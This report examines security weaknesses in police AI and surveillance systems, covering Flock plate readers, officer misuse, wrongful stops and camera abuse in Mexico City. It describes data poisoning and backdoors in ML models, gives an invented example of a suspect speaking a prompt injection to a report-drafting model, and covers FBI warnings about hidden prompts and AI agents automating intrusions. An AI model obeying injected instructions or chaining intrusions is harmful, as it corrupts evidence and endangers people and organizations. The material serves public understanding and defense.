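# Security vulnerabilities of AI systems in law enforcement: hacking, data corruption and the risk of discrimination or physical harm

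## What AI police use and how it can be attacked

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to trace cars and people, estimate who may commit a crime and where, sort evidence, draft reports, and steer robots and drones. Most of this software relies on machine learning. For face recognition, a training program derives a statistical model from a large set of photographs, so no programmer writes out the rules. The model can then process new photographs. Some tools are simpler, and a risk score may be little more than a weighted checklist.

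Police AI systems all run on ordinary computers, cameras and networks, which gives an attacker several ways in. "Attacker" here means anyone who uses a system against its owner's wishes, whether an outsider or an officer with a login. A successful attack often harms someone who neither owns nor runs the system, such as a driver, a suspect or a witness. The European Parliament warned in 2021 that people could deliberately feed police AI wrong data to bias its results.

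### The systems and the decisions that rest on them

| System | Data that goes in | Output | What an officer decides on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License plate reader | Photographs of passing vehicles; a list of wanted plates | Searchable records of where each car was and when; an alert if a plate is on the list | Whether to stop a car; whose movements to examine |
| City camera network | Live video from streets and buildings | Recordings, and sometimes the track of one person or vehicle | Where to send officers; whom to follow |
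| Face recognition | A picture of an unknown face; a gallery (the stored faces to search) | A ranked list of candidates, or an alert when a score passes a set threshold | Whom to investigate, stop or arrest |
| Risk score for a person | Age, past arrests and convictions, sometimes interview answers | A number that estimates how likely the person is to offend or reoffend | Whom to watch or visit; courts use similar scores in deciding on release |
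| Crime forecast for a place | Dates, locations and types of recorded crimes | A map of areas with high predicted crime | Where to patrol |
| Digital evidence tools | The contents of seized phones; body camera video | Sorted files, with some messages or pictures flagged | What to pass to prosecutors |
| Report-writing tool | Sound from a body camera | A draft police report | What to sign as a true account |
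| Robots and drones | Camera and position data; an operator's commands | Video and movement, in rare cases force | Whether to enter a building; whether to use force |

Most of these systems give advice, and an officer decides what to do with it. But an AI-drafted report becomes part of the evidence once an officer signs it, and a command to a robot or drone moves the machine directly.

A police department rarely controls every part of such a system. It may rent cameras from a company that keeps the images on its own servers, check plates against a national agency's list, and let other departments search its records. A weak password at one of these organizations can expose data from all of them.

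### Five things an attacker can do

*Gaining access* means entering a system without permission, or using permission for a purpose the owner didn't intend, as when an officer looks up a former partner's car. *Monitoring* means watching what the system holds or does, such as by viewing live video, copying a gallery or reading which names detectives have searched. *Altering* a system means changing something inside it, such as a record, a setting or the software itself. *Disabling* it means stopping it from working when the police need it. *Corrupting* it means feeding it false data, so that it gives wrong answers even though nobody has changed the software.

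Security engineers describe the damage using three properties. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see information, and monitoring violates it. Integrity means data and software are correct and work as their owner intends, and both altering and corrupting them violate it. Availability means the system works when someone needs it, which disabling prevents. Gaining access violates confidentiality as soon as the intruder can read anything, and it often makes the other attacks possible.

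A careful check can find an altered setting, such as a lowered face recognition threshold, because it differs from the value in the administrator's records. Corrupted data can be harder to detect because it may arrive through the same channel as true data and look just like it. Corrupting data may also require no break-in, since anyone can show a street camera something misleading.

### Ordinary flaws and flaws peculiar to machine learning

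Many weaknesses in police AI are ordinary security flaws unrelated to AI. A camera may still have its factory password because its buyers never changed it. A search portal may lack multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A device may run old firmware (its built-in software) with a known flaw that gives an intruder root access, meaning full control. License plate readers have had flaws like these. The usual fixes are changing the password, adding the second login step and installing the update.

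Machine learning adds other kinds of weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. It doesn't cover attacks on the surrounding computers, which it leaves to ordinary cybersecurity, or errors that arise without an attacker. The taxonomy therefore covers only some of what can go wrong with a police system, though these are the problems a conventional security check is most likely to miss.

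Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, which classifies or scores, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. They sort attacks by when they happen (while the model is learning or after it is in use), by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker controls and knows. The goals largely match the three security properties, though researchers in this field say "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the limits an owner has put on a system. In policing, a contractor who labels training photographs controls training data. A detective with a face search account has what the taxonomy calls query access, the ability to submit inputs and see results. A passer-by controls only one input, his own face, but that can be enough for an attack.

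Engineers can't repair such a weakness in an AI model the way they repair an ordinary software bug. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop convened by groups at Georgetown and Stanford, lists several differences. The weakness arises from the interaction of the training data and the training method, so engineers can seldom predict it before the model exists. Repairing it may require retraining, which is expensive and makes the model somewhat less accurate, or may not be feasible at all. If an organization updates its model often or runs locally adjusted versions, a flaw and its fix may both apply to one version but not another. People also disagree about what counts as an attack, since someone who wears sunglasses past a face recognition camera may be trying to evade it or just shielding their eyes from the sun.

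Defenses have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one research team that defeated 13 published defenses and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider a few approaches resilient, including adversarial training, in which engineers add correctly labeled manipulated examples to the training data. But this usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. No widely used machine learning method has the kind of mathematical security proof that supports much of modern cryptography.

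### Poisoning, adversarial examples and prompt injection

*Data poisoning* means adding or changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. For example, if a vendor retrains a risk score every year on arrest records, an insider could add several hundred invented arrests of people from one neighborhood. The next version would associate that neighborhood with reoffending and raise the scores of everyone who lives there, including people whose own records are accurate. This differs from adding a false arrest to one man's file, which raises his score without changing the model.

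Poisoning can also have narrower effects. A targeted attack makes the model fail on a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a particular pattern during training, and the finished model behaves normally until the attacker shows it that pattern. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels in an image. A backdoor is hard to find by testing because the model appears to work to a tester who does not know the pattern.

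An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a working model misread it, without touching the training data. A wanted man might wear eyeglass frames printed with a pattern that causes a police camera's software to find no match, or to match him to another person. Researchers have demonstrated such frames against face recognition. The attacker does not need to know the model's inner workings. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries to the target, and an attacker can also practice on a substitute model, since an image that fools one model often fools another.

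Outside the laboratory, people have mostly used cruder methods than mathematically optimized patterns. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that state workforce agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of others, or used deepfakes. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the same service. These cases involve benefit fraud rather than policing, and an applicant holding a phone has more control over the picture than a pedestrian under a street camera. But they suggest that a police force that prepares only for optimized patterns would overlook the more likely attacks.

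*Prompt injection* is text or speech placed in material that a language model reads, which the model then treats as an instruction. It works because these models receive instructions and data together, with no firm boundary between them. For example, a suspect who knows that software will draft the arrest report from the officer's body camera could say aloud a command to leave the knife out, without having to break into any system. If the model follows the command and the officer signs without noticing, the report will be wrong.

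That scene is invented, but the FBI has warned about the danger it illustrates. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of December 5, says that attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices and customer tickets that an organization's internal AI tools read. The FBI advises that any tool that reads untrusted outside material should be unable to change records without human approval. For a police department, such material would include public tips, files from a seized phone, and anything said near a microphone.

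### From a compromised system to a harmed person

An intruder who adds a license plate to a list of stolen cars can trigger a false alert even when every component works as designed. A camera photographs the car, the software reads the plate correctly and finds it on the list, and a patrol car receives the alert.

The officers now have to decide how far to trust the alert. People tend to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, including what they see themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Trust is also fairly reasonable here. If nearly all past alerts have been right, checking each one seems like a waste of time, and that record makes a single planted entry more convincing. Comparing the plate with the photograph won't reveal the problem, because the plate matches. A dispatcher asked to confirm the theft will give the same false answer if they look at the same list.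 Only a source the intruder hasn't reached, such as the registered owner, would expose the error.

Officers who stop a driver they believe is a car thief may approach with guns drawn, and a sudden movement by the frightened driver can then lead to injury or death. A false face match or an inflated risk score causes harm more slowly, through an investigation, an arrest, or a night in custody.

Challenging the result afterward is hard. The driver may never learn that software prompted the stop. A defense lawyer who finds out needs the access logs, the list as it stood that day and perhaps the model itself, all of which belong to the police or to a vendor that regards them as trade secrets. Even proof of an error may not keep the evidence out of court. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers had arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn months before but left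 in its database. The US Supreme Court let prosecutors use what the officers found when they searched him, because the mistake was isolated negligence. The Court said it would treat knowingly false entries by police differently, but it did not consider entries planted by an outsider.

### Bias with and without an attacker

A police system can discriminate even when nobody has attacked it. Its training photographs may include too few people from one group, or its arrest records may reflect where officers patrolled more than where crimes took place. Its output may also influence which data is collected to train it later, creating a feedback loop. An attacker can deliberately cause similar discrimination by poisoning the data or changing a threshold for only one district's cameras.

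In a hypothetical example, a face recognition system checks 10,000 innocent people from group A and 10,000 from group B. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, is 0.1 percent for A and 1 percent for B, so it produces 10 false alerts in group A and 100 in group B. The higher rate for group B could come from a limited set of training photographs or from sabotage by an insider with a grudge. In both cases an officer tells each of those 100 people that the computer found a match, and a single false match does not reveal the cause.

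Finding the cause requires comparing the training data with an untouched copy, or the system's settings with a log of who changed them. A person under arrest does not have access to these records. Even the operator may struggle, because if the vendor updates the model every few weeks, the version that made the match may no longer exist. A known bias also makes an attack harder to notice, because staff who expect more errors for group B will not find a few more suspicious.

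The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Revoking a login shuts out an intruder who still has one, but correcting a model that learned from skewed records requires better training data. Security work can also affect fairness. Vassilev and colleagues note a trade-off between making a model robust against manipulation and guaranteeing that it treats groups equally.

### Who attacks, and what AI agents have changed

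Criminals have reason to find out whom the police are watching and to erase or falsify police records. Foreign states can use a city's cameras to track its officials. Insiders, such as officers and contractors, already have access, and their misuse is hard to tell apart from their normal work. Activists may want to expose or stop a surveillance program. Security researchers look for the same flaws to report them, often by testing devices they have bought themselves. Much of what the public knows about police technology comes from these researchers.

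In 2023, Musser and colleagues wrote that attacks on machine learning models had so far occurred mostly in research settings. Participants in their workshop expected more attacks wherever attackers could gain money or a strategic advantage. Conventional hacking was already common, and it became cheaper in the autumn of 2026.

The cause is the AI agent, a program in which a language model plans a task, uses software tools to carry it out, and adjusts to the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the change in a blog post on November 24, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using such agents since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers take frameworks that security testers built to probe clients' networks and run them on cheap open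 models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. These tools work faster than a person, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use ARTEX, the most common of these tools. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that it "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques."

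In Martin's account, the NCSC stressed that the agents had found no new kinds of flaw, that they are noisy and so easy to detect for now, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is reassuring for an organization that follows good practice. A small police department with an old camera server used to be partly protected because it was not worth a week of a skilled intruder's time. That protection shrinks when an agent can search for weaknesses in minutes. The NCSC's own example is a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

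The FBI warned on December 5 that since at least October attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against organizations worldwide, "including government and law enforcement". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses the term "super intelligence" for AI because of a presidential order. The attackers combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. They also take over the accounts and keys that programs use to communicate with one another, the sort of connection through which police departments share license plate records and camera feeds.

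In its warning, the FBI named no victims or culprits and did not say that anyone had tampered with a face match or a risk score. Earlier that week, Skinner writes, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, some on state and local governments. On November 23, The Record, the news site that published Martin's article, ran a headline about a reported second data breach at the FBI involving the National Crime Information Center, the national database in which American police look up stolen cars and wanted people. Copying its records would breach confidentiality, but if intruders could also change them, a false entry could reach patrol cars across the country.

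## License plate readers: the Flock Safety network

Flock Safety is an American company that supplies license plate readers to police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations. Its cameras stand on roadside poles and photograph passing vehicles. Flock told Axios that it has more than 120,000 cameras (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, August 2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) wrote in May that the network spans 49 states and that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with the company. The network's weaknesses are unusually well known because researchers and one group of hackers have taken the equipment apart, and because many improper searches by police officers are on record.

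### From a photograph to a national search

A passing car triggers the camera to take a burst of pictures. One camera took about 28 images of a typical car and more than 100 of some, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Software on the device crops the useful frames and sends them over the cellular network to Flock's servers, where other software reads the plate and estimates the car's make, model and color. The record can also include damage, aftermarket wheels and bumper stickers, according to a ZDNET article that beSpacific quotes.

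Police can search by these features without knowing the plate number. Schneier's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* quotes a 2024 company presentation that calls the description a "Vehicle Fingerprint". The same kind of search can single people out by religion or politics. The technology news site 404 Media reported that Flock searched real cameras for "Star of David" and "white truck with a trump sticker" through an account named Flock City PD, apparently to demonstrate what officers shouldn't search for.

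Officers can search stored records, each with a time and a place, to see where a car has been. Flock kept these records for 30 days by default until August 2026, when it cut the default to one week in some places. Officers can also receive alerts for plates on a *hot list*, which are tied to stolen cars, missing people or arrest warrants.

Many departments let other agencies search their records. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), citing an earlier WIRED investigation, reports that more than 2,000 agencies could search the cameras of Alpharetta, Georgia, including colleges, airports and the inspector general of a federal agency that manages government buildings. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026), kept by a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, includes the case of a Texas sheriff's deputy who searched 83,000 cameras for a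 woman who had allegedly had an abortion. Because of this sharing, an attacker with one officer's password may be able to see the movements of cars across the country, while one who breaks into a single camera gets only the pictures on it.

### Flaws inside the cameras

In 2025, Jon Gaines, a security researcher who publishes as GainSec, reverse engineered a Flock reader and documented flaws that could give root access (summarized in Constantin, *Why just destroy them*, 2026). Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) lists the main ones. The company's engineers had left on a debugging interface, which technicians use to inspect a device during development. They had also written passwords and connection details into the software. A customer can't change such a password, and anyone who extracts it from one device may be able to use it on others. The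 oldest cameras ran Android 8.1, a version of Google's operating system from 2017.

An attacker with root access to a camera could copy that camera's pictures, stop it from working or replace its software. It is less clear whether the attacker could also change records on Flock's servers. Neuburger, in *Flock Camera Vulnerability*, repeats a claim, made in a video, that login data captured from a camera would let an intruder replace stored images, but no such replacement has come to light.

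Flock called the flaws immaterial. The company wrote that an attacker would need physical access to a camera on a pole and knowledge of its internals, and would "still not be able to gain access to footage" because the device keeps images only briefly after sending them to the cloud. It saw no need to repair cameras already on the street, though it promised updates over the network. When Gaines collected his findings in a white paper that November, Flock Safety (2025) repeated that an attacker would need physical access.

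Because exploiting these flaws requires physical access, nobody can use them to take over thousands of cameras from another country. But this requirement protects a camera on a roadside pole much less than it protects a server in a locked building, and people across the United States have been pulling Flock cameras down. The claim about footage stood for sixteen months, until hackers opened one of the cameras.

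### Stolen police logins

An attacker with an officer's password does not need physical access to a camera. An *infostealer* is malware that copies the passwords saved on a computer and sends them to criminals, who often sell them in bulk. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reports that data from such infections included several Flock-related logins of government users. A security researcher also found Flock accounts for sale on a Russian cybercrime forum.

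Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful, but Flock did not require departments to use it. In November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate. They argued that Flock broke federal law by not requiring multi-factor authentication. Flock answered that it had made this the default for new customers a year earlier, but it remained optional for existing customers.

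Someone with a stolen login can see whatever the officer could, often including other departments' cameras. Officers add plates to hot lists by hand, so an intruder might be able to add one too if the stolen account has that right. The intrusion would be hard to spot quickly in the search log, because the searches would appear under the officer's name. Outsiders can also get a login without stealing it. Louisville disciplined a detective for sharing his with a federal drug agent, according to the Institute for Justice. The exposure of Flock logins is documented, but no public report identifies a search that an outsider ran with a stolen password.

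### Cameras open to the internet

Flock also makes a camera called the Condor, which follows people rather than plates. It can turn, tilt and zoom in on a face automatically. In December 2025 Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, found Condor cameras streaming on the open internet and told Gaines. The two located many of the cameras through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. At least 60 were open to anyone, without a username or password.

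For 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, a reporter stood under one of the exposed cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, one camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades, and another filmed him minutes later. The picture was sharp enough to show what the man was watching on his phone. Other feeds showed children on a playground. Jordan said he had identified specific people from the footage with publicly available tools.

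Visitors could also download 30 days of video, read log files, run diagnostics and change settings. 404 Media did not report that anyone had altered a camera, but a burglar who found the control panel might have been able to change how a camera recorded before breaking into the shop beneath it.

Flock blamed a debugging interface that had been temporarily reachable from the internet. The plate readers had a similar flaw, a development tool that engineers had left switched on. According to the 404 Media podcast, the company called the exposure "an isolated configuration issue" and said the video was "comparable to what can be observed from a public roadway". The comparison fails because a person on the sidewalk can't go back through a month of footage, follow a stranger from one camera to the next or access the camera settings.

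The word "isolated" is doubtful too. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that Flock also accidentally exposed training material and a panel that tracked the work of the people who label its footage. Some of these workers are in the Philippines, and their labels train the software to recognize what is in the footage. An intruder who could change the labels could poison the training data. Outsiders could see the panel, but nothing suggests that anyone changed a label.

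### A camera taken from its pole

In September 2026, a group that calls itself stegan0gram pulled down a Flock camera mounted above a road and made a near-complete copy of its storage. 404 Media and WIRED analyzed the files together. Flock had said that on-device encryption protected its cameras, but several sections of the storage were unencrypted. One of them held a key that unlocked another section containing recordings, including 27,321 silent video clips of one or two seconds each. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed locked.

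The camera's logs covered about 21 days, spread over several periods. In that time it took roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles, or nearly 2,400 vehicles a day. The hackers did not necessarily recover all of these images. The camera's software also scans for people and bicycles. Tests on the clips found people in 11 of them, all on motorcycles, and the reporters found no sign of active face recognition. The plate detector sometimes mistook other objects for plates, such as an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

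The hackers read and copied the data, and neither outlet reported that they had changed anything in Flock's records. But they now have the camera's software, and they say they are publishing their method so others can repeat it. Anyone with a copy of the software can search it for more flaws without taking down another camera.

The findings appeared on September 16, the day two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act, a bill against the cameras. Flock replied that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the flaw through its disclosure program, and that it had too few details to assess the claims, but none of this rebuts the evidence. As TechSpot noted, the recovered footage seems to contradict Flock's statement that physical access would not expose footage. The logs also show that the camera ran out of space and failed to store a full-resolution picture over 27,000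 times, which is hard to reconcile with prompt deletion.

### What Flock has repaired

A week later Flock's head of security published *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), a summary of the company's yearly penetration test, in which a company pays outside specialists to break into its systems. It reports that the firm Bishop Fox worked from January to March with full access to the source code and found 36 issues, including two critical and seven high-severity ones. Flock had fixed 24 by September, including all nine of the most serious, and Bishop Fox had confirmed the repairs. This is better evidence than a company's word alone, but the public summary does not describe the critical flaws, and its severity levels account for only 28 of the 36 issues.

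Flock also added Secure Boot to its older cameras. Secure Boot checks a digital signature at each stage of startup and lets the camera run only software that the manufacturer has approved. This should make it much harder for someone to take down a camera, install altered software and put it back. Secure Boot does not encrypt pictures, so the protection of stored footage still depends on where the camera keeps its encryption keys. Flock left Android 8.1 on its first-generation cameras and said its own engineers would write the security patches.

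Castaldo says nobody has reached the company's cloud through a stolen camera. No public evidence contradicts this, and in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026), an outside expert agreed that hackers had not breached the cloud network in the September case. But outsiders can get data without breaching the cloud. Someone with a stolen police password can log in and read records there, and strangers could view a month of video from the open Condor cameras without breaking in.

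### Readers from another company

Security researcher Matt Brown took apart a plate reader not made by Flock and found that it broadcast its video and the plate, make and model of each passing car. He then found more than 150 such readers streaming openly on the internet, as he explained in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. WIRED reported in January 2025 that the maker was Motorola Solutions.

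"Those are supposed to be on private networks," Brown said. The cameras' designers had assumed that only trusted people could connect, so putting a camera on the open internet removed its main protection. Brown found live data exposed to viewers and did not describe changing any of it. Flock's failures are therefore partly industry-wide. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Flock in August 2026 and extended it in September to Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026).

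### Officers who search for themselves

People with valid logins have done most of the documented spying through plate readers. According to Fortune (2026), a Washington Post investigation in August 2026 found more than 50 officers whom authorities had accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing the readers. The Institute for Justice lists 197 incidents, a broader count that includes wrongful stops and improper sharing between agencies.

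Many of the cases involve former partners. A Texas officer who ran 25,000 unauthorized searches went to prison, according to Money Talks News' *One of Nation's Most Prolific Flockers Sent to Prison for Misuse* (2026). Kentucky police arrested an officer accused of using the cameras more than 2,000 times to track his ex-girlfriend, according to Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026). The Institute for Justice says that she had a protection order against him and that the system still let him search.

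Other searches served personal grudges or helped criminals. Deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, looked up one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against a colleague. An analyst and an officer in Akron, Ohio, tracked a prominent critic of the police and gave "activist recording" as the reason. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested an officer for looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle at a drug suspect's request. That search required no hacking, but it could have got the investigator killed.

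Flock asks officers to enter a reason for each search, but the field does little to stop misuse. Hawley's *Why I Am Investigating Flock* describes a Milwaukee officer whom prosecutors charged with searching his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times. He typed "investigation" each time. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la".

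In August 2026 Flock required all its customers to use software that looks for misuse. This should help catch officers who search one plate hundreds of times, many of whom internal audits have already uncovered. But a single search on behalf of a drug suspect looks like ordinary police work, so software that looks for unusual patterns would probably miss it.

### Wrongful stops with no attacker

Plate readers also lead police to stop the wrong people even without tampering. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) reviewed press reports and court records and found at least 27 such cases since 2018. The institute's running list has since grown to 36. In nearly two-thirds of the 27 cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. Cameras misread the plate in about a third of the 27. In the rest,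 officers had entered wrong information or misunderstood the system's output.

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on a man's license plate as a 2 and reported his truck as stolen. Officers held him at gunpoint, set a police dog on him and jailed him for several hours. He was also charged with resisting arrest and obstructing official business, but the charges were later dismissed, according to MotorBiscuit's *Dodge Ram License Plate Misread by Flock AI*.

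In November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had no plate number, so they searched Flock by the car's appearance and found a match. They arrested the driver and a passenger, Hugo Parra, whom a witness had also identified at the roadside. The camera had made no reading error, but according to Parra's lawyer, Parra had been five miles away. The lawyer told Marx and Hargrove (2026), in *A Flock license plate reader linked a San Diego man*, that the car in the Flock record "could not have been in both places simultaneously". Parra spent nearly a month in jail. *Two men sue the City of San Diego over alleged wrongful arrest* (Coffey, 2026) reports that he and the driver sued the city in August 2026.

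San Diego also faces a claim from Jorge Luis Soto, who alleges that a false plate reader identification led an officer to shoot him without cause (Hargrove and Balc, 2026, *'Mistakes happen'*). The claim is a step before a lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on the allegation.

Errors like these are common because wanted cars are rare. *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Flock advertises 99 percent accuracy, while the Institute for Justice cites a company claim of 93 correct captures in 100. Even 99 percent accuracy allows many false alerts. Suppose cameras read a million plates, of which 100 belong to wanted cars, and misread one plate in every hundred, or 10,000 in total. If one misread in a hundred happens to match a plate on the hot list, police receive 100 false alerts alongside about 100 true ones.

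The few local figures available are about as bad or worse. Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts over two years for stolen cars or cars used in felonies, and the camera had misread the plate in 71 percent of them. In Oak Park, Illinois, typically a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem. Other towns may do better, but hardly any publish such numbers.

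An officer can catch a misread in seconds by comparing the photograph with the plate on the list, but many don't. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a stop in which a reader mistook a 3 for a 7 and none of the officers checked. The driver was Black, as was the driver in another case EFF recounts. EFF argues that the readers can worsen discrimination because too many officers react recklessly to an alert. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens to Black drivers compared with others. Still, the same rate of camera errors could injure one group more than another if officers are quicker to draw a gun on its members.

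### What a false record could do

An attacker who added a plate to a hot list would cause an error that is harder to correct than a camera's misreading, because the photograph would match the list. The Institute for Justice reports that police repeatedly stopped each of three Colorado drivers because officers had put their plate numbers on a hot list by mistake. One Colorado driver had trouble getting a wrong entry removed even after the error was known. According to Gadget Review's *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*, the county would not correct the record without the real suspect's identity, which was secret because of the continuing investigation.

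A deliberate entry could do the same to a chosen person, in every town whose police receive alerts from that list. The stop could turn violent even if the attacker didn't intend it, because how a stop unfolds depends partly on the department. Kalmowitz (2026) recounts in *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* that officers in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained an auto journalist and his wife in June 2026 over a wrongly flagged Range Rover. The officers told the couple that the Minneapolis police "definitely would've come at you with guns drawn".

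Altering a stored record could cause harm that is harder to notice. In the San Diego case, the time and place on the photograph showed that police had the wrong car. If someone had changed that time by half an hour, the same photograph would have supported the charge, and Parra's lawyer would have lost his best evidence. Deleting a record could protect a guilty driver or remove an innocent driver's alibi. Someone can also create a false record without using a computer, by attaching a copy of a stranger's plate to a similar car, even when every part of the system works correctly.

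At least one alteration, made by a police officer, has been proved in court. In August 2024 Michelle Berling, an officer in West Chester, Ohio, tampered with evidence in the investigation of a woman's death. WCPO's *West Chester Twp. police officer indicted on felony charges for tampering* reports the prosecutor's allegation that she had altered Flock camera data and images. She pleaded guilty to one count of tampering and received five years of probation. According to the judge, Berling had failed to retrieve plate reader information that a detective had asked for, then created false records to hide the mistake. WCPO quotes the judge as saying that this "calls into question the integrity of the entire investigation".

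Neither the prosecutor nor the judge made clear whether Berling changed anything on Flock's servers or only falsified the copies she handed in. Copies are easier to alter, and Secure Boot would not have prevented someone from altering them. It would help if investigators compared each exhibit with the original record before Flock deletes that record, which can now happen after a week.

No outsider is publicly known to have altered a Flock record or planted a plate on a hot list. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a planted entry would look much like the clerical mistakes in Colorado, and police seldom publish their errors. Hawley has asked Flock for its files on accuracy and security and for a list of "any known or suspected misuse" since 2021, according to Axios' *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras* (2026). Flock can decline unless the Senate issues a subpoena.

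## City cameras used to find and kill people: Mexico City and Tehran

A search for one car can show a drug suspect who is investigating him. Officials say attackers used city camera networks to help find people, some of whom then died, in Mexico City in 2018 and in Tehran in 2026. A drug cartel had hired the Mexico City attacker. Israel's intelligence services carried out the Tehran attack and had reportedly had access to the city's traffic cameras for years.

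### The cartel's hacker in Mexico City

The Mexican case became public in June 2025, in two short passages of *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) by the Office of the Inspector General (OIG), the US Justice Department's internal watchdog. The audit examined how the FBI protects its agents and informants from "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the FBI's term for collecting and analyzing data on a large scale to connect people with places, events or things.

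In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of the cartel led by Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, someone connected to the cartel contacted an FBI agent and said the cartel had hired a hacker who offered services for exploiting phones and other devices. The hacker had watched people go in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel. One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché, an official who works with the local police.

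The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain a list of calls made and received, along with the phone's location. According to the FBI, the hacker also used Mexico City's cameras to follow the attaché through the city and identify people the attaché met. An informant who never phones the embassy won't appear in the call records, but a camera can still film that informant at a meeting. Someone watching the cameras can use the phone's location to choose which ones to check.

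The case agent said the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and in some instances to kill them.

That agent is the only source for the killings. The FBI supplied the case to the auditors, who used it to illustrate a threat and were not investigating the deaths. They wrote in the main text that the cartel killed people "in some instances", but used the looser phrase "intimidate and/or kill" in an appendix. As Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) notes, the auditors did not name the hacker, the attaché or any victim. They also did not say how many people were killed. The classified version of the audit may contain more.

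It is also unclear how the hacker got the phone data or used the cameras. Reuters changed its headline from "hacked phones" to "used phone data", which was sensible because someone can get call records from a phone company without hacking the phone. The hacker could have broken into the camera network, bought a password or paid an operator to look.

Mexico City's camera center, C5, replied on June 28, 2025. In its *Tarjeta informativa* (2025), it said it knew of no successful intrusion into its core system. That does not rule out a hack, because a hacker could have used an operator's login, making the activity look like the operator's, or might have reached individual cameras without touching the core system. C5 also said the Americans had not specified whether the cameras were public or private, but this objection is weak because the auditors wrote of "Mexico City's camera system".

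C5 stressed that the events took place under an earlier city government. It says it now requires multi-factor authentication, encrypts its data and logs every session, which should make a corrupt operator easier to identify. But the city has quadrupled the number of cameras since then, so an intruder who got in would see much more.

### The FBI's response

The FBI could not repair another government's cameras, so it could only change how its own people travel, use phones and meet sources. In December 2022 the auditors warned the FBI's director that the bureau's response was "disjointed and inconsistent". The next month the director placed the threat in the bureau's highest risk category, and the FBI formed a team of senior officials to find the weaknesses in each division and plan remedies.

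When the auditors asked for the team's analysis, they received a single page of generalities covering three of the six categories the team had set itself. The FBI's counterintelligence division had already produced *Anatomy of a Case*, a far more detailed study of how surveillance could expose a typical investigation. The office leading the team had not heard of it until the auditors asked about it, and the team's page omitted most of the weaknesses the study identified.

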